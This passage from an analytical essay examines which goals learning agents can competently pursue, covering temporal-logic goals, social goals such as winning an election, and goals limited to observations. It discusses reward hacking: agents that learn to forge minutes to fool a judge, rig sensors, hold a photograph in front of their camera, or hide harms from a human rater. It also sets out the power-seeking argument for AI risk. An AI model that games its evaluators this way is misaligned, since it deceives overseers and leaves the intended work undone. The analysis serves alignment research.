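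No experiment can last forever, and these attempts ran ten times as long as those in training. If GenZ-LTL's risk on that task stayed constant, it would have about a 48 percent chance of getting through ten such attempts in a row without breaking the rule, and no chance of obeying it forever. These results measure how slowly an agent fails, much as discounted survival does. GenZ-LTL had no violations on three similar tasks in LetterWorld, where moves are exact.

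GenZ-LTL's success with so many formulas is also partly due to a shortcut that lets one skill cover a huge number of goals, as in the bit-flipping puzzle. The robot has a separate distance sensor for each color. Before the readings reach the policy, a program relabels the sensor for the target color as "reach" and merges the sensors for the forbidden colors into one labeled "avoid". Reaching blue without touching green is therefore the same task for the policy as reaching yellow without touching magenta.

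Working one step at a time can also fail when an early step interferes with a later one. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues changed ZoneEnv so that entering a purple zone makes all the green zones disappear. On three tasks where this mattered, GenZ-LTL succeeded 49 to 65 percent of the time. Their system, StructLTL, takes later steps into account and succeeded 92 to 94 percent of the time. In a simulated warehouse, where the sensor shortcut doesn't work, one task was to carry a crate to a region without putting it down on the way. StructLTL succeeded 95 percent of the time, DeepLTL 67 percent, and a version of GenZ-LTL without the shortcut 6 percent.

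StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two steps but had high success rates on tasks with up to 12. In the warehouse, it also trained on conditions that combined at most two facts, and it succeeded 77 to 97 percent of the time on tasks that combined three.

These results extend the state-reaching demonstration, because the agents competently pursued goals with structures they hadn't seen in training. The training tasks were all finite, even for the systems that later attempted unending ones. But the goals vary much more in structure than in content. In ZoneEnv, every formula is about the same few colors, so a person can specify an elaborate route through the zones but no other kind of goal.

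### Goals over whole experiences

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose a more general way to define goals. They call a sequence of actions and observations an experience. Each policy produces a probability distribution over experiences, and a goal is a ranking of these distributions. A "telic state" is a group of distributions that the goal ranks as equally good.

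In their example, someone can walk to a park by six routes. If the only goal is to get to the park, all six belong to one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into two telic states: those that pass a café and those that don't. The goal determines which differences between experiences matter, and the agent learns by bringing its behavior closer to a telic state it prefers.

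This definition easily covers sequences, maintenance and avoidance. It also describes the survival problem neatly. The goal "never C" puts the policies with 1 and 10 percent risk in the same telic state, while discounted survival puts them in different ones. But the definition gives the designer no basis for choosing between goals.

Amir and colleagues also argue that telic states would help with tasks such as visiting several places in order, each within a time limit. They write that an ordinary state space for such tasks would generally have to be exponentially large. That seems too pessimistic for some versions of the task. If missing a time limit sends the agent back to the start, it needs to remember only its current stage and the time since its last success. Five places with limits of 20 steps each require 82 memory values, or 2,050 states on the 25-cell grid.

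Agents that use telic states still need memory. A person on the way to the park, for example, has to remember whether they have had coffee. The goal only determines what is worth remembering. Amir and colleagues predict that agents built this way would learn long sequences faster, but they haven't yet shown this. For now, the proposal is more informative about which goals people can define than about which goals agents can competently pursue.

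### Restrictions on deployed agents

People usually give AI agents restrictions in ordinary language, and no program checks every step against a formula. The violation rates from ZoneEnv therefore don't measure how reliably agents follow restrictions given this way.

Even an agent that obeyed a restriction as reliably as it finished its tasks could fall short if the restriction must never be broken. If it finishes 99 percent of its tasks, it has done a lot of useful work, and a later failure doesn't undo that work. But if it obeys the restriction in 99 percent of runs, it has a 63 percent chance of breaking the restriction at least once in 100 independent runs.

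### Which temporal goals the demonstration covers

The state-reaching demonstration clearly extends to finite sequences, prohibitions that last until the agent reaches something, and conditions it has to maintain until a deadline. With enough memory in the state, all of these become targets. They are also more informative than single targets, because Richens and colleagues' theorem requires success at long sequences.

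A goal of maintaining or avoiding a state forever requires scoring policies over the whole future. Ranking policies by their probability of never failing puts a perfectly safe policy first, if one exists. But if every policy will eventually fail, that probability is zero for all of them, and the designer has to choose another measure, such as discounted survival.

The conversion from rewards to targets also works for discounted survival. Suppose the world has a 1 percent chance of ending at each step, and the agent succeeds if C hasn't happened before the world ends. The scores of 0.50 and 0.09 are then the two policies' chances of success. But this target is still the designer's substitute for "never C", and the bridge example shows that the substitute can favor a policy under which C is certain to happen eventually.

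It is hard to state an unending goal precisely enough to compare imperfect policies, and a more capable agent would face the same difficulty. But none of this suggests that unending goals are incompatible with intelligence. GenZ-LTL pursued several of them quite well after training only on short tasks.

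## Goals defined by other people

However elaborate a temporal formula is, a program still has to determine at each step which conditions hold, such as whether the robot is in the green zone. Some goals, such as being elected treasurer of a club with nine voting members, depend on conditions that consist partly of what other people think.

### What makes someone treasurer

The philosopher John Searle calls facts of this kind institutional facts. *Social Ontology* (Searle, 2006) gives their usual form as "X counts as Y in context C". A certain piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill in the United States, and the winner of a certain vote counts as treasurer under the club's rules. The paper's physics and chemistry aren't enough to make it money, because people also have to treat it as money.

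The vote works the same way. Suppose six of the nine members raise their hands when someone reads out the agent's name. This makes the agent treasurer at the annual meeting, but not at a rehearsal for a play about the meeting, even if every hand is in the same place. Searle's own example is a dog at a football game. The dog can see a man carry a ball across a line, and someone could train it to bark whenever this happens. But it can't see a touchdown, because it can't represent the crossing as counting for anything.

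Institutional facts also depend on people continuing to accept them. Leezenberg (2011) notes that revolution can result when people stop believing in a president's legitimacy. It is less clear how many people have to accept the fact. Flynn, in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, defends Searle against the objection that a theory based on collective acceptance can't make sense of dissenters. The agent is probably still treasurer if two of the nine members insist that the vote was invalid, but probably not if eight do.

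### Still a set of states

None of this rules out treating the goal as a set of states. Searle points out that although money exists only because of people's attitudes, those attitudes don't depend on what anyone else thinks of them. A complete description of the world would therefore include the attitudes, along with the rules in force.

If each of the nine members votes for or against the agent, the votes can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and 256 of them give the agent a majority. If the vote counts only when the club has announced the meeting properly, the state needs one more bit, and the goal becomes a set of 256 states out of 1,024. Relabeling can also work with sets. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, a 2026 paper on robot goals, replaces the single substitute goal with a set of substitute goals.

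Searle adds that elections are open to objective knowledge, so there is usually a fact about who won, but the difficulty is finding it out after every attempt. Matthews and colleagues note that relabeling assumes "oracle access" to the reward function, meaning that whoever relabels an attempt can always check whether it achieved the new goal. Comparing coordinates is enough to check a goal about a box on a table, while checking the goal about the treasurer may require an investigation.

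### Three ways to check

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair. One part is a compact description, which the policy takes as input. The other is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress toward the goal. The words "be elected treasurer" supply only the first part. The second could come from a program, a learned judge or people:

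| Source | What it might check | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test | Whether the minutes list the agent as treasurer | Someone forges the minutes or forgets to update them |
| Learned judge | Whether the club's emails suggest that the agent won | The judge mistakes a confident announcement for a result |
| Human verdict | Whether the members consider the agent treasurer | The members disagree, or take too long to ask |

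In most of the work that Colas and colleagues survey, engineers hand-write the test for whether a goal has been reached. Such a test is fast, but for an institutional fact it usually checks what Searle calls a status indicator, such as a uniform, a wedding ring or a certificate. The status can exist without the indicator, and vice versa. Searle cites Hernando de Soto's observation that many people in poorer countries have no deed to land that the people around them accept as theirs. A program that looked for deeds would record that all of them had failed to reach the goal of owning land.

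A learned classifier can handle goals that are hard to program. Two of the systems in the survey trained one to decide whether the agent has done what a sentence describes, one system using an expert's examples and the other using descriptions of the agent's own exploration. But the sentences described tasks like growing a blue object. Colas and colleagues list social and cultural settings among the open challenges, and note that deep reinforcement learning rarely considers social interaction except as direct teaching.

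The members' verdict has an authority the other two lack, because their acceptance is part of what makes the agent treasurer. A hired rater who reads a transcript is just another fallible judge. But consulting the members would require a club election for every attempt, and agents often need many thousands of attempts.

Being elected is one of the easier social goals to check, because each of the nine members marks a ballot and anyone can count the marks. There is no such procedure for checking whether the goal "be trusted by the members" has been met.

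### What a judge's mistakes do to relabeling

Hindsight relabeling can't produce a false success when each state serves as its own goal, but it can when a judge decides whether a goal was met. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at various club goals and happens to be elected treasurer in 10 of them. A judge then chooses which attempts to relabel as "be elected treasurer". It identifies all 10 true successes but also wrongly passes 2 percent of the other 990, or about 20. Of the roughly 30 labeled successes, about two thirds are false.

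The same judge does much better when success is common:

| True successes in 1,000 attempts | False successes | Share of labeled successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 20 | 66% |
| 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% |

So the labels are worst early in training, when the agent needs relabeling most. For 90 percent of the labels to be correct when there are only 10 true successes, the judge could wrongly pass no more than about one failure in 900.

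It also matters which failures the judge passes. If it passes every failed attempt with the same 2 percent probability, a behavior that truly succeeds with probability p appears to succeed with probability

p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.98p

This rises with p, so the best behavior still looks best, and an agent that compares success rates can eventually find it. But if false minutes fooled the judge 30 percent of the time, all 20 mistakes could come from 66 attempts in which the agent circulated them. Forgery would then appear to succeed far more often than honest campaigning that works 5 percent of the time, and the agent would learn to forge.

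*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applied relabeling to language-model agents that use websites and software tools. An agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit has failed, but its run shows how to achieve a slightly different goal. The system summarizes what a failed run accomplished, writes a new request that the run would satisfy, and keeps the run and request as a pair if two different language models approve. It accepted 2,145 (71.5 percent) of 3,000 failed runs on one set of web tasks. Human raters judged 97.1 percent of the relabeled pairs correct, which implies that about 62 of those accepted were incorrect.

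These labels are much cleaner than the treasurer's because the system chooses the goal to match the attempt. In the treasurer example, the goal is fixed and few attempts achieve it. If an agent never won an election, the system would give it new goals such as "give a speech to the members", which are useful practice but don't teach it how to win.

On 200 web tasks that the agents hadn't trained on, relabeling raised success rates by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on successful runs alone. Ding also gives a rough lower bound on the benefit:

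p · Δ − (1 − p) · ε

Here p is the share of labels that are correct, Δ is the gain from perfect labels, and ε is the harm from a false label. With p at 0.971, relabeling helps if ε is up to 33 times Δ. With the treasurer's p of about 0.34, it helps only if ε is less than about half of Δ.

### Physical goals in company

Adding other agents doesn't by itself make a goal social. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents to reach a shared goal without rewarding partial progress. In battles based on the game StarCraft, the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. The researchers compared their method with two standard ones that received a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. On the easiest of five maps, their method won about three times as often as the better of the two.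 On the other four, it was the only method that won any battles.

Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, developed a related method and tested it on 18 tasks, some for single agents and some for teams. It matched or beat agents trained on detailed hand-made rewards on 12 of them. One task requires agents to make connections across a shared grid, which gets harder as the grid fills up:

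| Grid | Agents | Success with a goal | Success with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 3 | about 91% | about 91% |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 46.2% | 39.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 23 | 10.7% | 0.6% |

The researchers also tried seven ways of specifying the goal and seven sensible reward functions on two of the team tasks. The choice of reward affected performance far more than the choice of goal.

These agents coordinate, and Nimonkar and colleagues saw them specialize and concentrate their fire on one target. But their goals are physical, so a program can check enemy health or a connection without knowing what any agent believes, and reaching the goal doesn't require anyone's acceptance. Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always be clear how to specify a task as a goal.

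### Goals that depend on what others think

Language models have helped extend goal-reaching methods to social settings. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) trained a goal-conditioned value function on summaries of conversations and games. In dialogue, the summaries describe what the participants seem to be thinking, and each training goal is a summary from later in the same conversation. This is ordinary hindsight relabeling, except that the state includes a description of other people's attitudes. Each label correctly identifies a later summary, but that summary may misdescribe what the participants thought.

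At each turn, GPT-4 proposes a strategy and the system generates four possible outcomes, two good and two bad. The value function estimates how likely each is, and GPT-4 can then revise its strategy. In one conversation about a charity, the system estimated a 58 percent chance that the listener would remain unconvinced, so it switched from praising the charity's achievements to offering evidence of its accountability.

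Hong and colleagues tested this on persuading someone to donate up to $2 and on Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In Avalon, the agent had to guide its allies without letting its enemies work out who it was. Over 100 test runs of each task, the results were:

| Method | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reasoning step by step | 21% | $0.54 |
| Value function without goals | 25% | $0.53 |
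| Full system | 47% | $0.87 |

Success in both tasks depends on other participants' attitudes, so the goals are more social than any in the team experiments. But the donor was GPT-3.5 playing a skeptic, and a program can record the final outcome of either task, a donation or the result of a game. The value function accepted many outcomes as goals, while the agent's overall aim in each task stayed fixed.

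Other researchers train one model to pursue many social goals. They use SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which each character has a private goal. In *Sotopia-RL* (2025), a language model reads the conversation and the goal and scores how far the character achieved it, which provides the main training signal. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes training a fairly small model on about 3,200 examples, with scores for seven criteria that include keeping secrets and following social rules. *SocialRL* (2026) reports tests on 90 everyday scenarios, 14 harder ones and a separate collection of 1,225. Its measures include the effect on the relationship, so an agent that wins an argument but damages the friendship can't do well on all of them.

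These models are goal-conditioned policies that receive their goals in words, and they are the best evidence that the demonstration extends to social goals. But language models play both characters and usually score the result, so the experiments can't rule out that an agent is learning what language models respond well to and rate highly.

The closest match to the treasurer is in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026). Language-model agents elect a manager every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private offers to individual voters. The program makes the candidate with the most votes manager and breaks ties at random. Because the program's count decides who is manager, this hand-written test can't be wrong, and the other agents can't undo the result by refusing to recognize it, as club members could. The experiment varies the rules to see how the agents behave,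 so it doesn't measure how well an agent can win office on command.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) likewise measures how elections affect a group. Groups with elected leaders had 55.4 percent higher welfare and survived 128.6 percent longer than groups without leaders. The candidates who won most often had profiles that favored rewarding the group.

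### When other people respond

Voters, unlike a box the agent pushes, learn from the agent's attempts to influence them. Suppose a flattering speech wins 60 percent of early elections, but only 20 percent once voters have heard it a few times. An agent that learns from equal numbers of early and later attempts will estimate its chances at 40 percent, twice the current rate. Adding the voters' memory of past speeches to the state would fix this in principle, but the agent can't observe their memories.

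Voters also respond to each other. In a leader-election game from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one agent switches its vote to a candidate built on the same model family and urges another agent to do the same. A candidate's prospects can therefore change without the candidate doing anything.

Relabeling has a further problem if people can see the agent's goal, because their responses may depend on it. Members who know that the agent wants the office may distrust a favor they would otherwise have welcomed, so an attempt made under another goal can be misleading evidence about how to get elected.

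The members can even change what counts as success. If they start requiring a two-thirds majority, the number of winning voting patterns falls from 256 to 130, although the words "be elected treasurer" stay the same. If they abolish the office, no voting pattern achieves the goal.

Winning can affect later elections too. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers elect a tax planner every year, and the winner's policy influences the next vote. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25 percent worse off. In a society of 100, the planner changed almost every year, so being elected once was a very different goal from staying in office.

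### A gap in the evidence

Most of the evidence that competence can be separated from goals involves physical goals. The experiments with social goals used simulated people and often a learned judge. None of these experiments tested whether one agent can competently pursue many different goals in a human group that adapts to the agent and can refuse to recognize the result.

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that social goals only require more understanding. A dog can't have the goal of scoring a touchdown, but Bostrom already makes an exception for minds too simple to hold a complicated goal. People understand elections, and some seem to want office for its own sake, so such goals are compatible with human intelligence. A critic would need a reason to think they are incompatible with greater intelligence, and Searle's account doesn't provide one.

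This reply works for the thesis, but improving the agent's understanding won't necessarily fix the training. A judge that accepts forged minutes rewards forgery even when the agent knows exactly what a real election is, and a more capable agent may be a better forger. The agent could end up with the goal of convincing the judge, much as an agent can get the right readings from its own sensors without changing the world. Training would then have failed to give the agent the intended goal, but Bostrom's thesis is compatible with this being very hard to do.

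## Goals limited to what the agent can observe

A robot can fool its own camera, much as an agent can win over a judge with forged minutes. Suppose someone gives a robot an image of a tidy room and tells it to make its camera view match. The robot can tidy the room, which produces a match with probability 0.6, or hold a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens, which produces one with probability 0.95. The photograph is the better choice if the goal is only to match the image, but it fails if the goal is a tidy room.

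### Inputs, goals and training signals

Three parts of a goal-conditioned system can depend on observations alone:

- **What the policy sees:** the robot chooses its actions from camera images and has no other access to the room.
- **What the goal is about:** the goal can concern the camera image or the room itself.
- **What training measures:** the reward can come from comparing images or from something else, such as a person who inspects the room.

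Every agent faces the first restriction, including people, who know rooms only through their senses. But a robot that sees only through a camera can still have a goal about the room. Here are the scores of the two options under four goals:

| Goal | Tidying | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The image matches | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| The room is tidy | 0.6 | 0 |
| Each counts for 1 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| A tidy room counts for 1 and a match for 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

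The photograph scores 0 in the second row because it leaves the room messy. When a match and a tidy room both count, the photograph scores highest if a match is worth more than about 1.7 times as much as a tidy room.

The training signal also affects which goal the robot learns. If the reward comes from comparing images, training favors the photograph even when the designer wanted a tidy room. If the robot never comes across a photograph in training, a reward for matching images and a reward for a tidy room both teach it to tidy, and its behavior doesn't reveal which goal it has until someone hands it a photograph.

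In Craftax, a program checks all 512 goals from the agent's observations. In the bit-flipping puzzle, the string is both the state of the world and what the agent sees. Critics of the demonstration could also argue, then, that such agents show only that intelligence can be combined with goals about one's own inputs. Bostrom's sand-counter, by contrast, has a goal about the sand itself. No single author makes the argument in quite this form.

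The critic's conclusion is a little too strong. Where the observation and the state of the world always agree, the evidence fits a goal about either one. But the defender needs evidence that favors the goal about the world, and this evidence doesn't.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* examines what idealized agents would do if they could control their own inputs. It splits the environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a "delusion box", which changes them in any way the agent has programmed before passing them on to the agent. At first the box changes nothing.

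One of their agents has a goal defined by its observations alone. It earns a utility of 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the honest route takes l steps and the box can produce suitable observations in m steps. The honest route is then worth 2⁻ˡ. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, using the box is worth at least P · 2⁻ᵐ. So the agent uses the box once

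P > 2ᵐ⁻ˡ

If tidying takes ten steps and a fake image takes one, the threshold is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2 percent, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks the box almost certainly doesn't exist.

This calculation assumes that the honest route always works. If it works with probability q, the threshold drops to q · 2ᵐ⁻ˡ, so an agent may prefer the box even when cheating saves no time. If q is 0.6 and the two routes are equally fast, the agent uses the box once it is more than 60 percent sure that the box exists.

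Ring and Orseau reached similar conclusions about an agent that maximizes reward and one that tries to predict its next input. Only their knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it learns little about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself. They present these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and the agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run exactly.

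A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that a goal about inputs is still a final goal. Bostrom's definition doesn't require a goal to concern anything outside the agent, and pursuing a certain image for its own sake is as pointless as pursuing paperclips. Such a goal can also require skill in the outside world. Ring and Orseau considered an agent whose code the environment can alter, and argued that under simplified conditions a reward-maximizing agent would behave exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

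This reply is correct, but it doesn't widen the range of goals. The delusion box even makes the range look narrower, because an agent with a perfect box only needs to be able to copy the goal into its own input. It could match a million different images that way, much as one rule for flipping bits covered every target string.

### Goals computed from a model of the world

A better reply is that an agent can pursue a condition it doesn't observe by acting on its beliefs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, worked out how to build such an agent. It first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then computes utility from the variables in the model, including variables it has to infer. For a yes-or-no condition, the calculation is

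utility = P(true) · (value if true) + P(false) · (value if false)

where the probabilities depend on everything the agent has done and observed.

In an everyday example, Hibbard can't see or hear two dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and judges from this belief that they are reasonably happy. Someone who cares about the dogs has a reason to avoid illusions about them.

In one of Hibbard's formal examples, three on-off variables follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1 percent chance of a random disturbance at each step. The agent can observe two of them and earns a utility of 1 whenever it matches the third. It can overwrite its own observations, but Hibbard proved that it won't, because it would then lose track of the hidden variable. Hibbard gives no figures for this loss, but they can be calculated from the example's rules. With its observations intact, the agent can always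 work out the hidden variable. After about 70 steps without them, it would be right about 72 percent of the time, and after about 350 steps it would do barely better than chance.

The random disturbances give the agent an incentive to keep observing. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws the same contrast more generally. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, while an agent whose utility is its reward signal gets maximum utility by fixing that signal at 1. The paper separately considers an agent that is still learning its utility function and could shift the evidence toward a function that is easier to satisfy.

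Hibbard's method works only if the agent's learned model is good enough to contain the thing the goal is about. The designer describes this thing in advance, for example as "John Smith" and "healthy", and the agent has to match the description to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the same proposal, adds that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures than self-delusion. For instance, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever their goals are.

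### The lamp in another room

Suppose a robot has the goal that a lamp in another room be on. The lamp is on with probability 0.8. The robot has a switch that turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on, and a light sensor that gives the right reading 90 percent of the time.

If the sensor reads "off", the probability that the lamp is on falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

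and the robot should flip the switch. If the sensor reads "on", the probability rises to 0.97 and the robot should leave the lamp alone. The table compares this plan with three others. The last column gives the chance that a fresh reading afterward is "on", if the sensor's errors are independent.

| What the robot does | Lamp is on | Sensor then reads "on" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.74 |
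| Flips the switch | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Reads the sensor and flips the switch if it reads "off" | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Rigs the sensor to read "on" | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A robot with a goal about the lamp uses the sensor's reading to decide how to act, while a robot with a goal about the reading itself rigs the sensor. The two robots have the same inputs and beliefs, and differ only in the utilities they assign to outcomes. If the first robot rigged the sensor, it would lose information that could have raised its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9.

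Without a sensor, the robot should leave the lamp alone. It will succeed 80 percent of the time but never find out whether it did. So an agent can pursue a condition it never observes, as long as it has some idea how likely the condition is and how the agent's actions affect it.

### What the model refers to

The lamp example assumes that the variable "lamp" in the robot's model corresponds to the actual lamp. *The Pointers Problem*, a post by John Wentworth, is about what such a correspondence consists of. Most things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are latent variables, which people infer instead of sensing directly. People also care about the actual condition of these things and not just their own estimates of it. For example, they want others to be happy and not merely to look happy.

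Wentworth describes an AI that tries to learn someone's values by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI then learns to prefer worlds in which the killings stay out of the news. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of the photograph placed in front of the lens, except that here the deceived observer is a person.

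One possible remedy is to make the AI serve the person's actual values instead of the person's impressions. But Wentworth points out that some latent variables in the person's model of the world may not correspond to anything. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy this desire. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks some variables do correspond to something. For example, even an alien could recognize trees as a pattern, because it could learn about other trees by examining one.

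One commenter objected that designers shouldn't impose a general rule for matching models. People often learn that something they valued isn't real, and they have views about how to adjust. The commenter wants an AI to learn which adjustments people would endorse.

The pointers problem is a serious obstacle to giving an AI a particular person's values. It is a weaker objection to the orthogonality thesis, because people have final goals about hidden things even though nobody has solved the problem. A person who leaves food out for ghosts has a goal and acts on it, whether or not ghosts exist. The problem matters more for the demonstration, because researchers need to know what a goal about something hidden corresponds to in the world before they can report that an agent competently pursues it.

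### Training on a hidden condition

If an agent can act on its beliefs about hidden things, the restriction to observations mostly affects training. Hindsight relabeling requires the trainer to know which state an attempt reached. When the robot's sensor reads "on", the trainer can confidently relabel the attempt as "get the sensor to read 'on'", but can only guess whether the robot achieved "get the lamp on".

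A simulator solves this problem because the program that runs it stores the state of the lamp. The trainer can use the true state for relabeling while giving the policy only sensor readings. In a real house, nobody records the state of every lamp. A trainer could install a better sensor or send someone to look, and the goal could then include states that the robot can't observe, as long as the trainer can.

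The trainer could also set the reward equal to the robot's estimated probability that the lamp is on. If that estimate is 0.8 in each of 1,000 attempts and the robot's estimates are accurate, the lamp will be on in about 800 of them. Rewarding each attempt with 0.8 therefore gives about the right average, even though the correct reward for any single attempt is either 1 or 0.

Rewarding beliefs works only if the model behind the estimates includes the ways the sensor can fail, such as rigging. A model that omits rigging would give a probability of 0.97 after every reading of "on", including rigged ones. Rigging the sensor would then earn 0.97 per attempt, while the honest plan would earn only 0.90. The robot would learn to rig the sensor, just as an agent learns to exploit the errors of a learned judge.

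### World models under partial observability

Knowing how the environment works could help an agent with goals about hidden conditions, but *General agents contain world models* proves that competent agents have this knowledge only when they can see the full state. Several later papers drop that assumption, including one at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. There, Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of such an environment.)

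The theorem requires resets, which return the environment to its starting conditions, because estimating a probability takes repeated trials from the same situation. In a fully observed environment, an agent can go back to a state and recognize it, but under partial observability it may not be able to tell whether it is back. A reset allows someone to start over and recreate the same history of actions and observations.

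Recreating a history exactly becomes impractical as the history gets longer. If each step has four equally likely observations, for example, the chance of repeating a particular ten-step history is about one in a million. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that lead to approximately the same beliefs. This adds a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

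They conclude that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model of its environment's observation dynamics. The model predicts what the agent will observe if it takes certain actions, but does not necessarily cover the hidden states behind those observations.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) explains why the hidden states are harder to recover. Several of them may fit the same observation, so the agent's chance of success is an average over all of those states. Different hidden dynamics can also lead to identical observable behavior, in which case we can't tell from the agent's choices which dynamics are real.

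Nayebi shows that competence requires predictions of observations and a memory that distinguishes important histories. Suppose a robot faces a closed door and has to bet on whether it would see a lit lamp if it opened the door. The probability that it would is 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another. A robot that can't remember which history occurred must bet the same way in both cases. If it always bets yes, it does as well as possible after the first history but wins only a ninth as often as it could after the second. Averaged over the two histories, it falls about 44 percent short of the best possible result, and Nayebi's theorem shows that no other way of betting does better without memory.

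Simple bets show only which outcome the robot considers more likely, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 produce the same bet. Nayebi avoids this problem by letting the robot choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Repeating the choice with different lotteries gives an estimate of the robot's probability. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and a robot that chooses perfectly, the typical error is at most 0.05.

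Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gets a stronger result by defining goals over the hidden states. Anyone can then estimate the hidden transition probabilities from a competent agent's choices, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can still be competent because the test goals have no deadline, so after its first choice it can do as well as possible by moving at random. It needs to know the hidden probability only to decide which of two outcomes to bet on. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

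Cifuentes's theorem covers more than what the agent observes, but only by assuming an agent that is already competent at goals about hidden states. It therefore can't show that training on observations would produce such an agent. Cifuentes also points out that if the goals concerned observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. For example, if everything in the environment looked the same, the agent would have nothing to learn.

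Goyal and Yadav's result is limited to goals about observations, but these can include observations other than the current one. A tidy room and a photograph of one look the same through a motionless camera. The robot would see the difference if it put the photograph down or drove across the room, and a model of observation dynamics can include this. A designer could therefore define the goal as "the room would look tidy from anywhere", which a photograph in front of the lens wouldn't satisfy. An agent that controlled all its future inputs could still satisfy this goal without tidying the room, and no goal of this kind could specify conditions that never affect any observation.

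### Describing a goal by its distances

An image also contains details that don't matter to the goal, such as the lighting in the tidy room. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, tried to remove such details by describing a goal through its distance from every other state. In a corridor of five squares, for example, the fourth square becomes

(3, 2, 1, 0, 1)

which lists the number of steps it takes to get there from each square. When moves can fail, they calculate the distance from the value function instead, since it already measures how near a goal is.

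Park and colleagues proved that this description contains enough information for an optimal policy, and that two observations of the same underlying state get the same description, however much irrelevant noise they contain. A full list of distances would be far too long in a realistic environment, so they train a network to predict distances and use its compressed description of the goal.

The researchers tested the method on 20 robot tasks, 13 with numerical descriptions of the state and 7 with images. On the numerical tasks, with one of three training algorithms, its average success rate was 41 percent, compared with 34 percent for unprocessed goals and 35 percent for the best earlier method. Success at moving two cubes rose from 35 to 60 percent, but at dribbling a ball it fell from 47 to 31 percent. The new descriptions were also more robust when they added noise to the goals in three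 test environments.

On the image tasks, the method matched or beat all its rivals in five of the seven. It failed completely on the other two, both puzzles, where agents given the unprocessed goal image succeeded 22 and 65 percent of the time. Those two failures pull its average over the seven tasks down to 30 percent, below the 38 percent for unprocessed images. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is processing the goal image separately from the current view, because the ordinary agent also scored zero when they made it process the two separately.

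The method can ignore surface details of an image, so a robot that uses it could treat a tidy room in the morning and the same room at night as one goal. However, the proof about noise assumes that every observation comes from exactly one underlying state. A photograph in front of the lens violates this assumption, because the same image can then come from a tidy room or a messy one. A closed door with a lamp behind it also violates the assumption, because the door looks the same whether the lamp is on or off.

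## Which goals the argument for AI risk needs

None of the goals in these experiments sounds dangerous, but the usual argument for AI risk doesn't need goals that do. It combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different final goals to favor the same means, such as staying in operation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

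1. Most possible final goals give an agent a reason to seek power.
2. Making an agent intelligent doesn't guarantee that its goal will be an exception.
3. Before deploying an agent, it is hard to be confident that training has removed the tendency.
4. An agent with superhuman abilities that seeks power could do catastrophic harm.

The orthogonality thesis supplies the second step of the argument for AI risk. That step doesn't require that every conceivable goal could be held by some agent. If capable agents could pursue only target states, the argument would still work, however many other goals this ruled out, as long as enough target states made power useful and nothing about intelligence led agents to avoid those states.

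### How convergence depends on the kind of goal

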